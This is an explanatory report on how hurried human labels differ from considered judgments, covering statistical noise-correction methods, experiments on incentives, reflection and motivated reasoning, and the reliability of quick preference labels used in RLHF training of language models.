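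*Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for combining many cheap sources of labels, cites a guarantee for a simple version of the model. If n raters label every item and their average accuracy a is above one half, the share of wrong answers is at most exp(−2n(a − 1/2)²). For 100 raters with an average accuracy of 70%, that is about 0.03%. But the 100 raters would get nearly all of the trick questions above wrong, so the real figure would be about 20%.

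### Correcting for known flip rates

Another approach changes how a classifier learns from labels, without considering who the raters are. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, code yes as +1 and no as −1. ρ(+1) is the chance that an item whose slow answer is yes gets the quick label "no", and ρ(−1) is the chance of the opposite mistake. They assume that the developer knows both rates and that the rates sum to less than one.

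A classifier normally learns by reducing a loss ℓ(t, y), a penalty for how badly its prediction t fits the label y. Natarajan and colleagues replace it with

ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − ρ(−y)) ℓ(t, y) − ρ(y) ℓ(t, −y)] / [1 − ρ(+1) − ρ(−1)]

Suppose ρ(+1) is 0.3 and ρ(−1) is 0.1, and a prediction has a loss of 0.2 if the slow answer is yes and 1.6 if it is no. The corrected loss is −0.5 when the quick label is "yes" and about 1.83 when it is "no". If the slow answer is yes, 70% of quick labels are also "yes", so the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 1.83, or 0.2, the same loss the slow label would have given. With enough quick labels, the classifier should therefore learn what it would have learned from slow ones. Without the correction, it would learn to answer yes only where the chance of a slow yes is above 67%.

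Natarajan and colleagues reached more than 88% accuracy on artificial data after flipping 40% of the labels. They flipped the labels at random within each class, so the data matched their assumption about the noise by design.

A developer with real raters needs to know the flip rates, but the share of quick labels that are "yes" isn't enough to determine them. If that share is 40%, the slow answers could be 40% yes with no errors, or 50% yes with the flip rates of 30% and 10% above. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) concludes that without prior knowledge of the rates or further assumptions, the model is "fundamentally unidentifiable", meaning that different values fit the same data.

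Knowing the rates isn't enough if they vary within a class. Suppose 70% of raters believe any true claim. Half of the false claims sound plausible, and 70% of raters believe those too, while the other half sound absurd and only 10% of raters believe them. Then ρ(+1) is 0.3 and ρ(−1) averages 0.4, so the rates sum to 0.7, as the method requires. For a group of similar claims, the correction converts the share s of "true" labels into an estimated share of claims that really are true:

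(s − ρ(−1)) / (1 − ρ(+1) − ρ(−1))

For the plausible false claims, this is (0.7 − 0.4)/0.3 = 1, so the correction estimates that all of them are true. For the absurd ones it gives −1, which is impossible for a proportion. The correction fails even though both flip rates are correct on average, because plausible false claims get the same votes as ordinary true ones.

### Seventy percent say yes

If 70% of quick raters answer yes to a single question, the slow answer could be yes, with 30% of them wrong, or no, with 70% wrong. Both possibilities predict the same votes, so hiring a million more raters would give a very precise estimate of the 70% without making either possibility more likely.

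The standard models still output yes, with great confidence. In a model where each rater is independently right 70% of the time, seven yes votes out of ten give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, for yes. Seventy out of 100 give (7/3)⁴⁰, or about 500 trillion to 1. This confidence comes entirely from the assumption that raters are more likely to be right than wrong on this question.

The other items in the dataset may not help. A more flexible model might find that votes split 80 to 20 on most items and 70 to 30 on a smaller group. That would suggest two kinds of item, but the votes would be consistent with the smaller group being either slightly harder questions or trick questions.

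Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, make the same point about labels that are less accurate for some groups than others. They argue that nobody can detect this bias from the data alone, because it is a mismatch between the label and what the developer wanted to measure. One of their examples is a US healthcare algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Because Black patients had less access to care, they cost less than white patients with similar needs, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A developer with accurate cost records but no other measure of illness could not have found the problem. Li and colleagues add that methods for combining noisy raters usually assume that raters' errors don't come from shared social biases. Their experiments show that when labels are biased, collecting more of them can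 make the resulting bias worse.

### Letting the error depend on the item

Much recent research drops the assumption that all items in a class are equally error-prone. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) observes that in practice the chance of a wrong label often depends on the item. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compared class-dependent and item-dependent noise by corrupting the same dataset ten times. Errors that depended only on the class were spread evenly across its items, while errors generated by a language model repeatedly fell on the same items, as they would if quick raters had an item-level bias.

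Classifiers in that study also tended to be less certain about the items with the most errors. A developer could use this uncertainty to choose which items should get a slow judgment. This method might miss errors caused by a shortcut that misleads nearly everyone, because a classifier is likely to be confident when the labels are consistent.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) reviews several models that differ in what a labeling error can depend on. The table compares them with the Dawid-Skene model.

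| Model | Chance of a wrong label depends on | Usual limit on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Nothing | Below 50% |
| Class-conditional noise | The true class | Flip rates sum to less than 100% |
| Dawid-Skene | The rater and the true class | Raters beat chance on average |
| Massart noise | The item | Below a fixed ceiling under 50% |
| Tsybakov noise | The item, often how borderline it is | May approach 50%, but on few items |

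The last two models allow some items to be harder than others, but still assume that a label on any item is more likely to be right than wrong. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) lets the two flip rates vary from item to item, but requires them to sum to less than one on each item. Its example is a blurry X-ray, which people mislabel more often than a clear one. A false claim that sounds plausible can break this condition because it pushes people toward the wrong answer, whereas blur only makes their answers less reliable.

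Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, drop the condition and work out what it costs. Let η be the probability that the slow answer to an item is yes, and η̃ the probability that its quick label is yes. They define the item's relative signal strength as

(η̃ − 1/2) / (η − 1/2)

or as zero if this is negative. If η is 0.9 and η̃ is 0.7, the strength is 0.5, because the quick label points the right way with half the margin. If η is 0.1 and η̃ is still 0.7, the strength is zero.

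They then prove a limit for yes-or-no tasks. If up to a share ε of the items may have little or no signal, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee an error rate less than ε/2 above the best possible one. If ε is 10%, that is 5 percentage points. More labels reduce a second source of error but not this one. This is a worst-case result, so a method whose assumptions happened to be right could do better on a particular dataset.

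Zhu and colleagues also find that ignoring the noise comes close to the limit. They trained a basic classifier on the uncorrected noisy labels, using image features that another model had learned without labels, and reached state-of-the-art accuracy on the CIFAR-N image-labeling challenge. So elaborate corrections may add little where quick labels usually match the considered judgment, and they can't be relied on where quick labels usually don't.

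*MIND* (2026) starts from the premise that no model can identify separate flip rates for each item without some constraint, so it assumes that each item's rates are a weighted mixture of a few basic error patterns. This suits raters who share a handful of shortcuts, but a developer would still need a reason to believe that a given pattern was a mistake and not the considered answer.

### Lowering the weight of a biased preference

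The Boltzmann model described earlier has a parameter for the rater's reliability, β, that seems able to handle bias. A developer could lower β for a comparison they suspect is biased.

Let d be the value of the option the rater chose minus the value of the one she rejected. Training reduces the loss −log(logistic(βd)), whose slope with respect to d is −β(1 − logistic(βd)). This slope is negative whenever β is positive, so training raises the value of the chosen option relative to the rejected one. If the two options start with equal values, the slope's magnitude is 0.5 when β is 1, 0.05 when β is 0.1, and zero when β is 0. Lowering β can therefore reduce the weight of a biased comparison, but can't make it count in favor of the rejected option.

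Varying the reliability β across comparisons can still change the result when raters disagree. Suppose three raters choose a tempting wrong answer and one chooses the right answer. If every comparison has the same β, the best fit gives the tempting answer a 75% chance of being chosen, and therefore the higher value, whatever positive β is used. If the three comparisons favoring the tempting answer have reliability β₁ and the other has β₂, the right answer gets the higher value once β₂ is more than three times β₁. To set these values, the developer has to know which answer the bias favors. Knowing only that the question is misleading would lower every β equally and leave the tempting answer ahead. If all four raters had chosen the tempting answer, no positive β values would rank the right answer first.

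Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried this with a language model as the judge of bias. If D is the judge's estimate of the chance that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, the comparison gets

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

On their larger dataset, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a score of 0.3 gave a β of about 0.95 and a score of 0.5 gave about 0.05.

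Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions that tend to trigger known human biases. BRU has 205 questions, 21 of them held back for testing, and CogBias has about 29,000. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a biased one. They simulated biased raters rather than collecting human ratings, marking the biased answer as preferred in three of every four comparisons. They then trained a reward model, which scores answers, and used its scores to train the small language model Mistral-7B.

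The table shows how often the trained language model answered correctly on CogBias. Before this training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did about as badly as 1. On BRU, which had only 21 test questions, the method scored 49.2% and the alternatives scored 9% to 10%. BRU also provided a test of the point about traps. Accuracy was 9.4% when the judge's scores reflected only whether the question was likely to induce bias, and 54.6% when they reflected the chosen answer.

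The judge in Horter and colleagues' system is a language model that already contains information about what biased answers look like, although they write that the system learned to avoid biases without "privileged information about the bias". On CogBias, the judge's scores were also systematically backwards for some types of bias. Deciding whether to reverse them is the same choice between two possibilities as in the 70% example, and the researchers made it using 20 examples with known answers for each type. They also tuned k and θ on CogBias to separate correct answers from biased ones.

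After calibration, the judge identified the biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs. Choosing the other answer would therefore have been right more often than the model trained on three biased labels for each correct one, which scored 67.6%, although the two figures come from different questions. The results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. Compared with a fixed β, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point on the four where it was less than 55% accurate.

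These results measure error against the datasets' correct answers, not against what raters would say after longer thought. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. Asking some of those people to think longer would show how often they then agree with the model.

### Any preference fits any behaviour

Christiano argued that even a complete record of what a person would do leaves open the problem of working out which of their choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a version of his claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

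They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, they choose a planner that ignores R and always produces the observed behaviour. For example, a rater who calls Romney's claim true might believe it and say so, disbelieve it and say the opposite of what she thinks, or have no opinion and call everything true.

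Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. One of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that everything she does is exactly what she wants at that moment, so she never makes mistakes. And for any sensible explanation (p, R), there is another of almost the same length in which she wants the opposite, −R, but her planner reverses what she wants before acting on it, with the same biases.

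They argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the ones in which she wants nothing or never makes mistakes, because it has to describe human error in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong that effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments, and the results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language.

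The theorem assumes the observer has perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour and surroundings, so more observation can't help. It also allows any planner, however strange. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They note that people often agree about one another's mistakes, and so must share some of these assumptions.

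A developer who treats the slow judgment as the correct answer is also making a normative assumption. This assumption is unusually practical because the developer can then observe correct answers by paying for some slow judgments.

### What a few slow judgments add

Paired labels, which are quick and slow judgments of the same items, can show what a 70% vote means for a group of items. Suppose a developer researches 100 randomly chosen claims that about 70% of quick raters believed, and the slow answer is "true" for only 20. For this kind of claim, a 70% vote then usually means the slow answer is "false", and the developer can interpret later votes that way.

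Paired labels can also correct an average. Take the average quick label over many items, then add the average of the slow judgment minus the quick label over the items that have both. If N items have only quick labels and n others have paired ones, the variance of the result is about

σf²/N + σd²/n

where σf is the standard deviation of the quick labels across items and σd is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use this formula to combine a machine's predictions with a few careful measurements, and trace the estimate to an older one from survey sampling. The arithmetic is the same when hurried people supply the predictions, provided that the developer collects both sets of quick labels in the same way. It doesn't require any theory of why the quick labels are wrong.

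Suppose 10,000 political claims have quick labels that average 0.55. The developer draws another 200 claims at random from the same source and collects both quick and slow judgments. On those claims, the slow judgments average 0.15 lower than the quick ones, so the corrected estimate is 0.40. Let σf and σd both be 0.2 and the standard deviation of the slow judgments be 0.3.

| Method | Estimate of the average slow judgment | 95% margin of error |
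|---|---|---|
| Quick labels alone | 0.55 | ±0.004 |
| 200 slow judgments alone | About 0.40 | ±0.042 |
| Quick labels plus the paired difference | 0.40 | ±0.028 |

Quick labels alone give the narrowest margin of error, but it is centered on the wrong number. The developer would need about 441 slow judgments to match the last row's precision without quick labels. If each slow judgment takes five hours, pairing saves roughly 1,200 hours of slow judging. The 10,200 quick labels take only 85 hours at thirty seconds each.

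Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb that plentiful quick labels reduce the number of slow judgments needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between quick and slow labels. In the example, ρ is 0.75, so about 56% fewer slow judgments are needed. They also show that when both labels are yes or no, no asymptotically unbiased method of estimating an average can beat this. With other labels, a method that allows for a curved relationship between quick and slow judgments may do better.

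Adding the paired difference can make the estimate less precise when the correlation is weak. If ρ is 0.25 and both kinds of label have a standard deviation of 0.3, the differences vary more than the slow judgments, and the developer would do better to ignore the quick labels. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the quick labels by a weight estimated from the data. With the best weight, these quick labels would reduce the number of slow judgments needed by about 6%. In the Ought project, the best predictions of slow judgments on political claims reduced squared error by only about 10%, which suggests a similarly small saving.

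The rule squares the correlation, so the sign doesn't matter. If half the slow answers are yes, quick labels that match them 30% of the time are as useful as labels that match them 70% of the time, because the pairs show whether a quick yes predicts a slow yes or a slow no. Either set saves about 16% of the slow judgments.

A developer might instead train a model to predict slow judgments from the quick labels and the wording of each claim. The model would look too accurate if it were tested on the same slow judgments it learned from. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses one small set of slow judgments both to train a model and to correct its bias, and finds that this gives more precise estimates than setting some of them aside for training.

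The developer should choose the pairs at random, or at least with known probabilities. Researching only the claims that quick raters disagree on would miss the ones that nearly all of them get wrong in the same way.

### From the average to a single claim

Correcting an average may leave every individual label wrong. In the first table of invented ratings, for example, the biases on the two claims cancel, so the average paired difference is zero and adding it changes nothing.

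To correct the labels on individual claims, the developer needs a model of how the bias varies. The simplest approach is to group claims by a visible feature and estimate a separate correction for each group. If labels are on average 0.4 too high for plausible claims and 0.4 too low for absurd ones, subtracting 0.4 from the first group and adding 0.4 to the second removes the part of the bias that plausibility predicts. The recalibration of crowds described earlier is similar but uses the crowd's own average as the feature.

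Using more groups captures more of the bias but leaves fewer pairs in each group. With 200 pairs in two equal groups and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the differences within each group, the standard error of each correction is 0.02. With 20 groups, it is about 0.06. Even a perfectly measured group average doesn't show how one claim differs from the rest of its group, so the corrected label for a single claim would still typically miss its slow judgment by about 0.2.

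A correction may also fail on a new kind of item. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume in their basic method that the items with careful measurements come from the same source as the rest, though they extend it to some cases where the sources differ. Suppose the developer learned to subtract 0.4 from the quick labels of plausible claims about state budgets, then did the same for plausible claims about sport, which are usually true. A sports claim with a quick label of 0.6 and a slow judgment of 0.7 would be corrected to 0.2, five times as far from the slow judgment as before. A few dozen slow judgments of sports claims would probably reveal the mistake, but more quick labels wouldn't.

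## Is the slow judgment itself free of bias?

Paired labels let a developer adjust quick labels towards the slow judgment, even when the slow judgment is wrong. If people make the same mistake after long thought as they do at a glance, their quick and slow labels agree and the developer finds no bias. If long thought adds a new mistake, the quick labels look biased even though they were closer to the truth. This may have happened in Ought's pilot, where people's squared error on political claims rose as they took more time.

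### A month's income for the right answer

If people make mistakes because they aren't trying, a large enough reward should prevent the mistakes. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 1,236 students in Nairobi (*Cognitive Biases*). Each student answered two questions without a bonus, then two of another kind with a bonus for a correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned each session to a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), a normal amount for such experiments, or 13,000 shillings (about $130), more than the median student's monthly income.

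Some questions were about base rates. In one, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. How likely is a woman with a positive test to have cancer? Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of those test positive, but so do about 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. The answer is therefore 80 out of about 1,030, or about 7.8%. Most people's answers are much too high.

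In another task, a friend claims that every card in his deck with an even number on one side is green on the other. Students saw four cards showing 3, 8, green and brown, and had to turn over only those that could prove him wrong. The right cards are 8 and brown, but people often turn over green, which can't disprove his claim whatever is on its back. A third task used the bat-and-ball problem and a version of the widgets problem with nurses.

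The researchers also wrote more familiar versions of the first two tasks. One gave the base rates as counts of women, with a diagram. The other replaced the cards with drinkers in a bar, some of whom might be underage. The table compares the large bonus with the small one.

| Task | Increase in time taken | Change in share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and nurses | 35% | +10 points |
| Base rates as percentages | 47% | −3 points |
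| Base rates as counts | 52% | +8 points |
| Numbered and coloured cards | 30% | −5 points |
| Drinkers in a bar | 28% | +3 points |

Across all tasks, students took 39% longer for the large bonus, so they evidently tried harder. But only the improvement on the bat-and-ball and nurses problems was statistically significant, and about half the answers to those problems were still wrong. The experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than 4 points on the percentages and the numbered cards, but not to rule out gains of up to 18 points on the counts and 14 on the drinkers. A group of 68 forecasters, mostly researchers, had expected the large bonus to raise performance by about 25%.

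The last task measured anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The last digit of each student's phone number determined whether they were given a starting number near 20 or near 80. They then said whether, for example, the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter is higher or lower than the starting number, and gave their own estimate. Each extra point in the starting number raised the average estimate by 0.49 points with the small bonus and 0.51 with the large one. Students who started near 80 therefore gave answers about 30 points higher on average than those who started near 20, with either bonus.

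If a developer used the large-bonus answers as the slow judgments, the quick labels on the harder base-rate questions would show little or no item-level bias, even though nearly all the quick and large-bonus answers were wrong. On the bat-and-ball problem, the quick labels would show some bias, but less than if the developer compared them with the correct answer.

These results also count against one version of the third view. If people are biased because they save mental effort for where it matters most, as Oprea and Woodford propose, offering them a month's income should have made them much more accurate. Enke and colleagues draw the same conclusion about a similar theory of anchoring.

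But the students had no way to research their answers, and even with the large bonus they averaged less than ten minutes per question. So the experiment shows what happens when people try harder with what they already know. A rater who spends an hour looking up how to interpret medical tests might do much better.

A better presentation helped more than money did. Across all bonus levels, students answered 11% of the base-rate questions correctly when they saw percentages and 26% when they saw counts. They solved the card task 14% of the time when it used numbers and colours and 57% when it was about drinkers.

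### More time without the rule

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, tried to separate the effect of time from the effect of knowing how to solve the problem. They gave 1,706 people on Mechanical Turk classic trick problems, including Linda the bank teller, and collected 23,292 answers. The gap mentioned earlier between hurried and reflective answers, 52% against 62%, comes from this study, which also had a control group who answered at their own pace.

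| Instruction | Typical time per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Give your first, intuitive answer | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Give your best answer | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Reflect deeply before answering | 41 seconds | 61.6% |
| Earn a $0.50 bonus if correct | 35 seconds | 60.6% |

Rushing people lowered their scores by 6.7 points, while telling them to reflect raised scores by just 2.7 points, a gain that was statistically significant in only one of the main analyses. Most of the gap between fast and slow thinking therefore came from rushing. By comparison, each extra correct answer on Frederick's three-question reflection test was associated with a score 9.5 points higher.

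Knowing the relevant rule made a much bigger difference. At least a day before the main test, everyone answered simpler questions that needed the same rules but had no tempting wrong answer. To solve the Linda problem, for example, people need to know that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. The simpler version asked whether Sally's car is more likely to be green, to have Bluetooth speakers, or both.

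In the control group, people who got both of the simpler questions about a rule wrong solved 26.5% of the matching trick problems, while people who got both right solved 68.5%. Part of this 42-point difference comes from general ability, because people who correctly answered the questions about an unrelated rule also did better, by 30.7 points. But knowledge of the matching rule remained the better predictor after Lawson and colleagues controlled for reflection, numeracy and knowledge of the other rules.

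This helps explain why extra time often does so little. If someone who doesn't know the rule about combinations spends another ten minutes on Linda, they will probably just compare her more carefully with a typical feminist bank teller. As with the drift bias described earlier, the quick label is then an unbiased estimate of a slow judgment that is also wrong.

It is plausible that time helps only people who know the rule, but the study's most direct test didn't support this explanation. The instruction to reflect didn't help those people more than it helped others. Perhaps they had already used the rule in the 33 seconds they took without any instruction. There was weak evidence that rushing hurt people who knew the rule more than it hurt others, as one would expect if they needed time to apply it.

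When developers collect slow judgments, their choice of judge may therefore matter as much as how long the judge takes. Someone who has never heard of base rates could think for five hours and still repeat the quick label's mistake, while someone with a statistics textbook could correct it in ten minutes.

### Does reflection serve politics?

On political questions, people may know how to find the right answer but use that skill to defend the answer they prefer, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. If deliberation makes this worse, slow judgments of political claims could be more partisan than quick ones.

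The best-known evidence comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013). The researchers gave people a table of results from an invented study, designed to mislead a hasty reader, and asked what it showed. Suppose, for example, that crime fell in 200 cities with a ban on carrying handguns and rose in 80, while it fell in 100 cities without a ban and rose in 20. Crime fell in a smaller share of the cities with a ban (71%) than of those without one (83%), but the ban looks effective because the 200 stands out.

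Kahan and colleagues asked people to interpret a table of numbers. When the table described a skin cream, more numerate people read it correctly more often. When it described gun control and the correct answer went against their politics, they lost that advantage, so the most numerate people were the most divided along party lines. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively. A numerate supporter of gun control might accept the obvious reading when it favours gun control, and work out the percentages only when it doesn't. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* describes a similar experiment by Kahan, in which people who scored higher on the reflection test showed more motivated reasoning about evidence on which political side is more closed-minded.

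If deliberation has the same effect, how far it shifts the average judgment depends on who the raters are. Suppose Democrats put a claim at 60% and Republicans at 40%, and long thought moves them to 80% and 20%. With equal numbers from each party, the average stays at 50% and only the disagreement grows. If 70% of the raters are Democrats, the average rises from 54% to 62%, and the quick labels appear to be 8 points too low. A developer who raised the labels by 8 points would add the Democrats' bias to them.

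Other researchers have struggled to reproduce Kahan's result. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that replicated it, six that failed to, and three with mixed results. Kahan had replied that such failures might come from small or unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the US population. They used the original numbers in the table and covered gun control and four other divisive topics.

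People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them by almost exactly the same amount whether or not it did. On gun control, the partisan gap was 19 points among less numerate people and a statistically insignificant 2 points among more numerate people. This is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, though the difference between the two groups could be chance. Rand had already argued against Kahan's theory, so this isn't a neutral test. However, the team preregistered its plans and confirmed with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough.

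The result also depends on how researchers define a person's side. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, ran the gun-control test on 1,000 adults. They found Kahan's pattern when they grouped people by prior attitude, but not when they grouped them by political identity. This fits Stagnaro and colleagues' objection that good reasoners may give more weight to what they already believe, not to their party. Such a person may doubt a surprising table for the same reason a doctor doubts a surprising test result. In Stagnaro and colleagues' own data, though, the benefit of numeracy didn't depend on prior beliefs either.

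Pennycook and Rand found that more analytical people were better at telling true news headlines from false ones, even when the false headlines suited their politics. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a survey of this research, reports that Ross and colleagues confirmed the finding with 1,973 people, but that Calvillo and Smelter found the opposite. A more recent review, *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation* (2026), concludes that analytical thinking usually protects people from misinformation but can make them more susceptible when they use it to confirm their identity.

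Most of this evidence compares people with different abilities, so it is weak evidence about what happens when the same person thinks for longer. The experiment by Bago, Rand and Pennycook described earlier did vary thinking time, and it found the same partisan gap in quick and slow answers. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found that hurried readers were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but their overall tendency to call headlines true didn't change. The evidence that partisan bias remains after deliberation is therefore stronger than the evidence that deliberation creates it.

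### Explaining a preference can change it

Deliberation may do more harm when people judge what they like. In an experiment that the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported in 1991, students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Some first had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam, and their ratings agreed less with those of expert tasters than the other students' ratings did. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their preferences to match. If so, asking for reasons can lead people to answer an easier question, such as which jam has a texture that is easier to describe.

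Many developers ask raters to justify their answers, hoping to get more considered ones. The jam experiment is a reason to check whether that request changes the answers, but it is too small and narrow to support a general warning against reflection. It also isn't obvious that experts should be the standard for what a student enjoys.

Requiring people to think for a long time may also backfire. Several experiments had seemed to show that people make better choices when they think unconsciously than consciously. Lawson and colleagues cite Payne, Samper, Bettman and Luce (2008), who traced this result to the conscious thinkers being made to deliberate for far longer than people normally would. People who chose at their own pace did as well as the unconscious thinkers. A developer who pays for an hour per item and makes raters use all of it may therefore get worse judgments than one who lets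 them stop when they are satisfied.

### Judgments with no agreed right answer

In a typical moral dilemma, a person can save several lives by sacrificing one. Philosophers still disagree about such cases, so researchers can't score the answers against a known truth, as they can with the bat-and-ball problem.

De Neys, who studied such dilemmas with Bago in 2019, reports the pattern described earlier, in which people who end up choosing to save the greater number have usually chosen it from the start. Quick moral judgments may therefore predict slow ones fairly well, but this doesn't make either right.

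Without an outside standard, "bias" can only mean a predictable difference from some other judgment, and the natural choice is the person's own later view. Suppose 60% of raters accept the sacrifice at first and 70% accept it after an hour. The quick labels then underestimate later acceptance by 10 points. A developer who calls those 10 points an error must also assume that the later view deserves more trust.

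There are often good reasons to trust a slow judgment over a quick one. After an hour, a rater may have noticed a consequence she had missed, or found that her first answer conflicts with what she believes about similar cases. But she may also have grown tired, or given too much weight to the argument she happened to read first. Her change of mind alone doesn't show which of these happened.

One check is to show a labeler her quick and slow answers, with the reasons she gave for each, and ask which she stands by. Another is to have comparable groups deliberate in different ways, for example alone, in discussion, or after reading the arguments in a different order. If the groups reach similar answers, the slow judgment is a stable target. If their answers depend on the procedure, developers have several possible targets and must choose one.

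### Bias relative to which slow judgment?

The same choice arises even when there is a right answer. In the study by Lawson and colleagues, people who reflected before giving a single answer were right 61.6% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people who gave an intuitive answer first and then reflected. That 2.5-point difference is about as large as the whole benefit of telling people to reflect, although it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for knowledge of the rules. Yu and Opfer found that people were 75% more accurate when they saw the data on number lines instead of in a table, so a developer who collected slow judgments from tables would have a different target from one who used number lines.

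We can add the method of deliberation, m, to the earlier definition of item-level bias:

b(q, m) = M(q) − S(q, m)

M(q) is the average quick label, and S(q, m) is the average judgment people reach by method m. The method includes how long they take, what they can look up and whether they talk to anyone. Suppose quick raters put Romney's claim at 0.6. Raters who spend an hour with the state budgets might put it at 0.2, while raters who also read an economist's case for adjusting for inflation might put it at 0.5. The same quick labels then have a bias of 0.4 by the first method and 0.1 by the second. Both figures are correct, so a claim that the labels are biased means little until the developer says which method defines the target.

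Slow judgments also vary from person to person, so a developer needs several of them to estimate their average. If individual slow judgments of a claim have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average of three has a standard error of about 0.14. A gap of 0.2 between that average and the average quick label could easily be chance, even if the developer knew the quick average exactly. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 25 slow judgments, or 125 hours of work on one claim at five hours each.

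This noise also makes a model seem less accurate than it is. If a developer tests it against one slow judgment per claim, even a model that perfectly predicted the average slow judgment for every claim would have a mean squared error of 0.25², or about 0.06. The developer might blame this error on bias in the quick labels, when it comes entirely from disagreement among the people who gave the slow judgments.

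## Quick preference labels in language model training

Chatbot developers use quick judgments to teach language models which replies people prefer. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read a prompt and two replies, and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model to score replies, usually by assuming the Boltzmann model described earlier. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

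Some quick preference labels come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives one minute as an example of how long such anonymous users take.

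Paid annotators can spend several minutes on a single comparison. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they took about 419 seconds to choose between two long replies to a deliberately difficult query, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. A developer can therefore learn much more about why a rater chose a reply for 9% more time, but the timings don't show whether slower annotators gave better labels.

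### Confident replies hide their errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a reply's tone affects how many mistakes people notice in it. They asked several language models for how-to guides, news summaries and product descriptions, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers then looked for errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 replies themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

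| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Careful check |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors where the careful check found the most. If they had overlooked errors at random, they would still have found more in the less accurate replies. The careful check covered only about 60 replies in each style, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that.

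The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair of replies, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read both replies and check each for seven kinds of error.

The two columns come from different people, so time alone doesn't explain the gap. The careful checkers were the researchers themselves, who expected assertive replies to mislead people and may have examined those replies more closely.

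Another of their tests suggests how the crowdworkers went wrong. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them replies that the model had written for a different prompt. Swapping replies this way makes them irrelevant but no less accurate, yet crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of a reply's quality and let it influence their other judgments, which would be another example of attribute substitution.

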